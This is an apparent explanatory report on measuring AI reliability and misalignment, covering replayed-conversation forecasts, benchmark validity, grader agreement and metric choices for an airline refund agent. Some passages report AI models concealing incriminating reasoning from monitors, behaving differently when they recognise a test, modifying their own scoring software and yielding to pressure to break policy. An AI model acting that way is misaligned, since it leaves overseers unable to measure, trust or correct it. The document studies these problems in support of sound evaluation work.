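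The detector and the tool simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. The misbehaviour rates are more direct evidence, because they were similar in simulated and real runs of the same model. OpenAI has continued to use simulation for agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. If the graders rely on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that they no longer detect.

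### New and very rare failures

An automated search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was the only significant new type of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behaviour was relatively common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

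Failures that are too rare won't show up in replayed conversations. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the uneven sample. This is the same principle as importance sampling. Replayed conversations could also supply the realistic queries that Jones and colleagues need for their extrapolation. Nobody has yet published a test of the two methods together.

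### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of ordinary test tasks as tests, the measured rate will be 0.01%, a hundredth of the true one. If it suspects a test in 5% of replayed conversations, the measured rate will be 0.95%.

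Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. They also had an AI monitor search GPT-5.2's chain of thought for metagaming, which means reasoning about how somebody might grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
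| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |

Replayed conversations are nearly indistinguishable from real ones by these measures, which is the method's clearest advantage. The model recognised ordinary tests almost perfectly, but this is less alarming because it often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not think about being tested while it works. The metagaming figures are a more direct measure of that, though they include only reasoning that the model writes down.

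This kind of reasoning, called metagaming, can develop without anyone training for it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that as its o3 model learned to solve harder problems, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its behaviour did not consistently improve as a result, and in several tests it kept misbehaving at a high rate. In one test about falsifying records, both metagaming and misbehaviour had almost vanished by release. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become more honest or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

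A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on a later OpenAI article, describes a finding that models with more metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A developer therefore can't correct for recognition by simply assuming that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

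### What outsiders can do with public chat data

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so a regulator or university can't repeat OpenAI's study. The best public substitute is WildChat, a million conversations collected from April 2023 to May 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

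*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If an outsider forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to about 100. Forecasts this imprecise can separate common problems from rare ones, but they can't show whether a developer has met a specific limit.

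Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents, such as misstating tool results, as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before agents were common, and about 3% of the sample is only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a grader has to know what the model was unsure of.

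Public data may be more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 public WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97.

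Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the correlation. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may be partly informative about how it would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following. A third possibility is that newer models do better on both measures, which would produce a high correlation even if the measures had little else in common. The correlation doesn't show that a model with a good WildChat score is safe in the situations Petri was built to test. The judge might also give higher scores to models from its own developer. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but both are OpenAI models, so this doesn't rule out that bias.

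Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their forecast rates before release and the measured rates afterwards. This could make outside checks easier without releasing private conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's count, but before relying on a new forecast they could see how often earlier ones had been right.

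## From a test score to a claim about behaviour

A good score on a narrow metric doesn't justify a broad claim by itself. It can support one only together with further assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put this as a formula:

measurement + assumptions → inference

A buyer who infers from a classifier's accuracy that it will resist attacks is assuming that the two are linked, and the evidence for that link is weak.

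### A chain of claims about one agent

Suppose an airline tests an AI agent that handles refund requests, and the agent completes 95 of 100 test tasks. The managers want to conclude that it is reliable, but they first have to establish several narrower claims.

| Claim | Assumption behind it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It passed these tests | The scoring is right, and the agent did the tasks without finding a way around them | Checks of the tasks and answer key, and records of what the agent did |
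| It would pass similar tests | The tasks are a large and fair sample, and nobody tuned the agent to them | New tasks written to the same rules |
| It will succeed in deployment | Real customers, tools and policies don't differ in ways that affect success | A supervised pilot, or test and field results for earlier agents |
| It is reliable in other respects | Agents that succeed often are also consistent, safe and aware of their mistakes | Separate tests of each property, or a proven link in similar agents |
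| It is reliable | These are all the properties that matter for this job, and each is good enough | An agreed definition of failure, operating conditions and a limit for each property |

This way of thinking comes from educational testing. Under the measurement theorist Michael Kane's argument-based approach, a score is valid or invalid for a particular interpretation or use, so a maths exam can be valid for placing pupils in classes but invalid for choosing engineers. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the standard procedure to AI. The tester states the intended inference, lists the conditions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. If the airline has evidence only for requests in English, the claim should be limited to those requests.

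Researchers use several kinds of validity to describe where such an argument can fail. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses internal validity for whether an agent's score reflects what the agent can do, and external validity for whether that ability carries over to real use. Predictive validity is how well test results predict later results under different conditions, so a tester can quantify it once both sets of results exist.

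Each link in a chain of claims may have good evidence and still not support the next. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) uses legal research as an example. One study might show that a language model answers legal questions well when it has the relevant text. Another might show that a research product built on the model produces good memos after lawyers have reviewed them. Both studies can be sound, but the first doesn't support the second because the systems, tasks and outcomes differ. Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the end of one link with the start of the next on what was studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the time period. His worked case uses hypothetical results, so the audit's practical value is untested, but the problem it addresses is real. He cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because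 of how they had built them. Other researchers tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Whether the score is right

Kirgis and colleagues read the records of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, close to the 24 that other researchers had found. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average rate of success on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of only 1.6% on the faulty half of the benchmark.

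Part of this rise may come from how the team searched for faults. It used tasks that nearly every agent failed as clues to what a fault looks like, so it was more likely to miss faulty tasks that agents passed. Such tasks probably exist, because *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The same benchmark can therefore understate one agent's ability and overstate another's.

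Caban's main concern is the graders. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters because raw agreement can be high for a useless grader. If 95% of an agent's runs succeed, a grader that always answers "success" agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common corrected measure, gives this grader a score of zero:

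kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance) = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0

In one study that Caban cites, software that searched answers for expected words had a kappa of 0.05 with each of two human graders. An AI judge reached 0.57, and the two graders reached 0.84 with each other.

The count of 26 can't be generalised to the field, because Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, and five of the 55 involved no grading. Many benchmarks also use a fixed rule, which always grades the same answer the same way but can still be wrong. For example, a rule that looks for "Paris" in answers to "What is the capital of France?" will always accept "Paris is not the capital".

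Caban also proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the evaluation would keep at most 42% of its validity. He calls this a heuristic and has not been able to calculate the total for any real benchmark. Multiplying them also assumes that the three problems are independent. If each number were the share of tasks free of one problem, the share free of all three could range from 25% (if the problems never overlapped) to 70% (if they overlapped as much as possible).

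### From these tests to similar ones

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are sufficient for generalising from a test to similar cases. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A confidence interval accounts for the number of examples. If an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks is about 89% to 98%. The other two conditions depend on how the benchmark was built.

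Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that they measured it | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Took tasks only from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
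| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% defined a property whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% figure for benchmarks with evidence of validity is generous, because an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, but its users have no particular reason to think so.

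How a benchmark's questions are chosen can limit what its scores mean. For example, examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on a benchmark built from such exams won't predict how well it handles large numbers, even if the benchmark has thousands of questions.

The review ends with eight recommendations, including defining the property precisely, sampling tasks deliberately and analysing errors. These are sensible, but the reviewers did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict anything better.

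### When people use the model

Deployment often adds people to the system, and a randomised trial, also led by Andrew Bean, shows how much this can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

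The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the team collected its data between August and October 2024. All three are far behind the models on sale in late 2026.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

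The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) fixed mislabelled axes in one figure and changed none of these results.

Information got lost in both directions between people and models. When people described the scenario themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. People then had to choose among the model's suggestions. About a third of those suggestions were right, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate.

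The gap of 60 percentage points in naming conditions probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours a model that lists many possibilities over a person who lists one or two. The question about which action to take allowed only one answer, and the gap there was about 12 points on average and not statistically significant for Llama 3. Still, having a model didn't help people on either question.

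Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario had no detectable relationship with real participants' success.

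The trial can't show how people would do with a current chatbot. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether users would benefit. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, so real patients might describe them better, or worse if they were frightened. Still, the trial shows that how well a model does alone can be a very poor guide to how well people do with it. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, would catch some problems caused by incomplete messages, but wouldn't show what people do with the replies.

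The airline faces a similar problem if real customers are pushier than simulated ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on all five attempts at a task about equally often, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The team concludes that some agents would fail badly in deployment. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has checked it against results with real customers. The team also recommends that developers publish their logs in a standard format, but the case study doesn't test whether this would improve decisions.

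### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

A buyer choosing between agents may only need to know which is best, and this is easier to learn from a test than how often each will succeed. Suppose success in deployment depends on the test score in the same way for every agent:

deployment success = 5 + 0.6 × test score

If agents that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the test succeed 41%, 47% and 53% of the time in deployment, a manager who expects 80% from the best agent will overestimate its success rate by 27 percentage points. That agent is still the best choice. The ranking stays the same for any straight-line relationship with a positive slope between test score and deployment success.

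*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a similar pattern in eight agent benchmarks. Ndzomga predicted agents' full results from a subset of the tasks, using data from other agents. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The R² for the scores, however, fell from 0.90 in the easiest comparison to 0.65 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 0.54 for a random fifth of the agents. For the unfamiliar scaffolds, the predictions ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

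This is weaker support for trusting rankings than it seems, because the subset is part of the full benchmark and the method partly compares scores with themselves. It also doesn't test whether a ranking carries over to another benchmark, let alone to real customers. Ndzomga's more modest proposal is to run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that everyone passes or everyone fails can't distinguish between agents. This rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, but it doesn't suit a buyer who needs an absolute success rate.

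Rankings change when a new setting affects some agents more than others. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out plans, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.64 to 0.45), so the public ranking may have been useless or moderately informative as a guide to the hidden one.

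Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. Strictly, predictive validity belongs to a test and not to any one agent, so they propose a separate score for each agent:

score = α × average result − β × instability of rank across new conditions − γ × spread of results across tasks

They have not chosen the weights α, β and γ or tested whether the score works. Their paper reports no new experiments and does not link any ranking to real outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent. To their credit, they state in advance which results would count against them, but one threshold is too easy to meet. They treat a correlation below 0.85 between old and new rankings as support for their view. With 13 teams, the measured correlation would fall below 0.85 by chance about a quarter of the time even if the true correlation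 were 0.9.

### What happens when developers optimise for a score

A metric can lose its value because people use it to make decisions, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Picking the version of a system with the best score is enough to cause it. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of an agent, all with a true success rate of 70%, and runs each on 100 tasks. By luck, the top-scoring version will score about 81%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, customers will still get a success rate of about 70%.

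Tuning an agent to a test can do more lasting damage. Suppose a test score is the sum of real skill and familiarity with the test, and the two are unrelated. At first, the standard deviation across agents is 10 points for skill and 2 points for familiarity, so scores have a correlation of 0.98 with skill. Then some developers start tuning their agents to the test, and the standard deviation of familiarity rises to 15 points. The correlation falls to 0.55, although the test and the spread of skill haven't changed. It could even turn negative if time spent on the test came at the expense of skill.

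This can happen without anyone cheating. In their benchmark review, Bean and colleagues explain that when many researchers try to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data.

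Agents can also exploit a metric directly. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents copied a bug fix from a later version of the code or changed the software that scored them. A refund agent trained to close more requests might learn to discourage customers from asking for a person. The share of requests closed might then no longer be a good sign of solved problems, even if it was before the training.

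Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a reused test can still give an informative score, but the margin of error may become much wider, so the test needs more examples. The airline could also keep some tasks hidden from the developer and replace them regularly.

### Whether a general ability justifies broader claims

One argument for drawing broad conclusions from a test score is that AI models, like people taking intelligence tests, may have a general ability that affects almost everything they do. If so, a good result on one test is evidence that a model will do well on many others.

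Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They then checked whether benchmarks for the same property agreed with each other (convergent validity) and agreed less with benchmarks for other properties (discriminant validity).

The capability results support a general factor. Rankings from different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with rankings from knowledge benchmarks, although summarisation did not fit this pattern. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same property, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all.

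The researchers also examined individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave every AI model a single ability, and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers. A large gain in AUROC from separate abilities suggests that the benchmarks measure different things.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
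|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| The same capability | 0.012 |
| The same safety property | 0.032 |
| Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

The last row shows the clearest limit on a general factor. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse at accepting harmless ones.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from a shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, rather than from ability. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same property did. Agreement between two tests is therefore more convincing when their formats differ.

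A benchmark intended to measure a specific trait can instead measure general ability. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. One describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the order was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

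Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues compare the situation to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn baby's health. The signs need not be correlated, which is why a doctor checks all five. Similarly, the parts of reliability can probably all matter without predicting one another.

It is therefore reasonable to expect from the general factor that a model with strong knowledge will also reason well, at least across models as varied as these, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The factor is less useful to a buyer comparing a few leading models, because their general abilities are closer together. Safety and other kinds of reliability still need their own tests. On Princeton's leaderboard, for instance, agents' accuracy had almost no correlation with how well they handled reworded requests.

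### What narrow metrics can support

A narrow metric is most useful for disproving a broad claim. A reliable refund agent must check customers' identities before paying them. If it skips the check in 20 of 100 sound tests, the claim that it is reliable is false, however well it does on other tasks. A perfect result on the identity checks would not prove the claim. Faulty tests can also produce failures, so the airline should read the records of the failures before rejecting the agent.

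Narrow metrics can also support narrow claims, which are often enough. The benchmark review describes GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on school maths problems and criticises only its use as evidence of logical reasoning. The airline can say with 95% confidence that its agent completes at least 89% of requests like those in its test. If the airline sends every other kind of request to staff, it may not need a broader claim.

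The remaining use of a test score is as a proxy, a measure that is easy to collect and stands in for one that is harder to collect. This works when somebody has shown a link between the two, such as the linear relationship between models' accuracy on ImageNet and their accuracy on its re-creation. The link needs checking again once developers start optimising for the proxy. An airline could build its own evidence by recording each release's test score and its later success with customers, but this takes a long time. Even if ten releases gave a correlation of 0.8, the true value could still be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

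Sometimes it is better to skip the proxy. Reynolds points out that a firm that tests its own procedure on a sample of its own cases may be bypassing the benchmark rather than building on it. If the airline supervises the agent through 500 real refund requests, the results directly support a claim about deployment, and the benchmark is mainly useful for deciding which agents to pilot.

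## Choosing metrics and thresholds for a particular use

No airline can test a refund agent for everything that might go wrong, and a general reliability score doesn't show whether the agent is good enough for one airline's customers and refund policy. The airline needs a few measurements that bear on its own decisions. It could choose them in seven steps, and a regulator could use the same steps to check its work:

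1. List the failures that matter and how severe each one is.
2. State the operating conditions.
3. List the decisions that depend on the evidence.
4. Match a metric to each failure.
5. Set a limit for each metric before seeing any results.
6. Spend the test budget where the results could change a decision.
7. Write down what nobody has measured.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of software experts for the US National Research Council, gives the reason for starting with failures instead of metrics. Large software systems do too many things for one simple metric to cover, and making every function highly dependable costs too much. Developers therefore have to state which properties users can depend on, and how much.

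### Failures, conditions and decisions

The first, fourth and fifth steps might produce a table like this one for the refund agent. The limits are invented.

| Failure | Harm | Metric | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund that the policy forbids | Lost money | Unauthorised refunds per request | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shows one customer's booking to another | Privacy breach that nobody can undo | Disclosures per attempt by an impostor | 1 in 1,000 |
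| Refuses a refund that is due | Customer has to appeal | Share of due refunds refused | 3% |
| Decides identical requests differently | Unequal treatment | Share of repeated requests with different decisions | 2% |
| Keeps a case that needs staff | Delay, or a wrong decision | Share of such cases not handed over | 10% |

The fourth failure is easy to overlook because each decision can look reasonable on its own. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two, which could make the airline legally liable. In 2024, New York City's chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

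The last failure requires a decision about scoring. Pan and colleagues count a case as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent could then get a perfect score by handing over every request, so the airline also needs a limit on how many cases the agent hands over.

The operating conditions should include the languages customers use, the fare rules, the payment tools, and any fraud the agent has to withstand. Dates can matter too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program that mishandles leap days and starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. Similarly, an airline that tested its agent only in October would know little about how the agent handles a Christmas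 snowstorm.

If the agent is safe only when staff check its work, the description should also include the staff. The National Research Council treats people as components of such a system, so the evidence has to include how likely staff are to do those checks.

The airline might have to decide whether to release the agent, whether to let it pay refunds without approval, and up to what amount. Listing these decisions helps save money on testing. For example, if every refund above $200 will need staff approval regardless of the test results, there is little point in measuring precisely how the agent handles larger refunds.

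### Matching a metric to each failure

The most thorough guide to this step comes from medical imaging. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that 73 experts developed over two years. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric, such as how common each class is, whether some errors are worse than others, and how accurate the reference labels are. The user then follows a flowchart from these answers to a set of metrics.

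The framework is meant to prevent three kinds of mistake. One is treating the task as the wrong type of problem. Suppose a scan shows one tumour that covers 9,900 pixels and two that cover 50 each. A program that finds only the large tumour marks 99% of the tumour pixels correctly but misses two of the three tumours. A metric that counts pixels would suit a doctor measuring a known tumour, but not a doctor looking for new ones.

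A second mistake is to choose a metric whose mathematical properties don't suit the data, such as an overlap score for structures only a few pixels wide, where a one-pixel error changes the score a lot. A third is to apply a suitable metric badly. If one patient supplies 90 images and ten others supply one each, a classifier that classifies only the first patient's images correctly has an accuracy of 90% per image and 9% per patient.

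Maier-Hein and colleagues also warn against choosing a metric because the developers used something similar to train the model. The system's purpose should determine the metric, which can then guide training. They generally recommend using several metrics with different weaknesses and checking each class separately, since a good overall figure can conceal poor results on one class.

When some errors are worse than others, they recommend expected cost, which generalises accuracy by giving each type of error its own price. For the refund agent it could be:

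expected cost per request = (share of requests that are due a refund × share of those refused × cost of a wrong refusal) + (share that are not due one × share of those paid × cost of a wrong refund)

Suppose 80% of requests are due a refund, a wrong refusal costs $40 and a wrong refund costs $400.

| | Strict agent | Lenient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Due refunds refused | 10% | 3% |
| Forbidden refunds paid | 1% | 5% |
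| Accuracy | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| Expected cost per request | $4.00 | $4.96 |

The lenient agent is more accurate, but the strict one costs less. The lenient agent would cost less if a wrong refund cost less than seven times as much as a wrong refusal, so the airline doesn't need exact costs. It only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below seven.

Another of the recommended metrics, net benefit, shows whether using a system is better than not using it. For a tumour classifier, the hospital first decides how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer. If the answer is 19, each false alarm counts as one nineteenth of a cancer found:

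net benefit = (cancers found − false alarms/19) / number of slides

Suppose 50 of 1,000 slides contain cancer, and the software flags 45 of them along with 190 healthy slides. For a hospital that would accept 19 false alarms per cancer found, the software's net benefit is (45 − 190/19)/1,000 = 0.035. Flagging no slides has a net benefit of 0, and so does flagging all of them, since (50 − 950/19)/1,000 = 0, so this hospital should use the software. A hospital that would accept only four false alarms per cancer found should not, because the net benefit there is (45 − 190/4)/1,000 = −0.0025. A fixed pass mark for accuracy would miss this difference because the software's error rates are the same in both hospitals.

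The evidence for the framework is expert agreement. At least 75% of the panel had to approve each component, and no more than 7% objected to any of them. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a method for proving one set of metrics better than another. The flowchart covers only image analysis. Its questions about how serious different errors are, class frequencies and grouped data also apply to a refund agent, but most of its specific recommendations don't.

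### Setting the limits

A limit should be based on how much harm is acceptable. If the airline receives 100,000 refund requests a year and can tolerate 100 unauthorised refunds, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The error rate of human staff is a useful check. If they make this mistake once in 500 requests, an agent that meets the 1 in 1,000 limit would be an improvement, while a limit of 1 in 100,000 would probably exclude an agent much better than the people it replaces.

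The right limit also depends on whether a person checks the result before it takes effect. The Princeton University researchers call the use augmentation if someone does and automation if no one does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unchecked. The researchers expect autonomous work that could endanger critical infrastructure or public safety to require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and in March 2026 they judged that no agent came close. By the rule of three, confirming such figures would take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

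### Five hundred trials without an unauthorised refund

Suppose the airline runs 500 independent trials, and the agent never pays an unauthorised refund. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unauthorised refunds is then about 0.6%, or six in 1,000. This is above the limit of one in 1,000, so the test doesn't support the claim. An agent that pays one unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests would usually produce this result, but an agent with a rate five times the limit would also produce it 8% of the time. Supporting the claim at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

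| Option | What it changes | Claim the airline could make | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 more trials | The evidence | At most 1 unauthorised refund in 1,000 requests | Even a good agent may fail one trial |
| A cap on refunds | The harm | Yearly losses stay below a set amount | Doesn't make mistakes rarer |
| Human approval | The system | At most 1 in 1,000 gets past the reviewer | The reviewer needs testing too |
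| A smaller claim | The promise | At most 1 in 160 | The airline has to accept more mistakes |

The airline could run more tests, but a good agent can fail a test that allows no failures. An agent that pays an unauthorised refund once in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000 trials. If the airline decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 4,750 trials for the same confidence, but this agent's chance of failing the test falls to 8%.

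The airline can run fewer trials by testing only requests where the failure can occur. Suppose the agent can pay an unauthorised refund only when the policy calls for a refusal, and 20% of requests are of this kind. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requests overall then equals 1 in 200 of these requests, and about 600 trials are enough. The saving depends on both assumptions. If 40% of real requests should end in refusal, the same 600 trials support a limit of only 1 in 500 requests overall. And if the agent sometimes pays too much on a valid claim, or pays the wrong person, these trials won't detect it.

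Suppose the airline caps refunds at $200 per booking. At the upper bound of 0.6%, the agent would pay about 600 unauthorised refunds a year, which would cost at most $120,000. If the finance department can accept that loss, the 500 trials are already sufficient, although the cap doesn't protect against privacy breaches. The cap has to apply to the total refunded on each booking, since the agent could otherwise make several small payments on one ticket. It also has to be enforced by payment software that the agent can't change. Pan and colleagues recommend such independent controls because an agent may not follow its instructions.

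With human approval, an unauthorised refund requires two mistakes, one by the agent and one by the reviewer. The airline could measure how often the reviewer errs by hiding 100 forbidden refunds in their ordinary work. Suppose the reviewer catches 95. To be 95% confident in the combined result, the airline can use a 97.5% upper bound for each error rate, which is 0.74% for the agent and 11.3% for the reviewer. Multiplying them gives 0.083%, below the 0.1% limit.

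If the hidden refunds are easier to spot than the real requests that fool the agent, this calculation will underestimate how many of the real ones the reviewer misses. Reviewers may also pay less attention after weeks of approving correct decisions, so the airline should keep adding hidden refunds after release.

Developers can make a smaller claim by accepting a higher limit on the error rate or by giving the system a narrower job. Narrowing the job raises the statistical bound at first, because fewer trials count. If 200 of the 500 trials involved flights that the airline itself had cancelled, the upper bound for those flights alone is 1.5%. But the airline's own records may show whether a refund is due for these flights, so ordinary software could check every payment. The National Research Council recommends limiting what a system does when evidence for the full version would cost too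 much. It also expects developers to combine tests with analysis of the design, because testing alone is usually insufficient.

For this airline, human approval is the best place to start because it limits harm while producing evidence. With 100,000 requests a year, staff would see 3,000 in about 11 days. If the agent proposes no unauthorised refund in that time, and the hidden cases show that reviewers would have noticed one, the airline can let it pay small refunds without approval and then expand in stages. A hospital or a power company may not have this option, since checking each decision can take as long as making it.

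### Combining several scores into one decision

Once the airline has several scores for each candidate agent, it needs a rule for choosing an agent. The table compares three invented agents and assumes that the airline knows their true scores.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
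| Requests without an unauthorised refund | 0.9920 | 0.9995 | 0.9996 |
| Plain average | 0.936 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| Average with 70% of the weight on unauthorised refunds | 0.969 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Worst score | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 | No | Yes | Yes |

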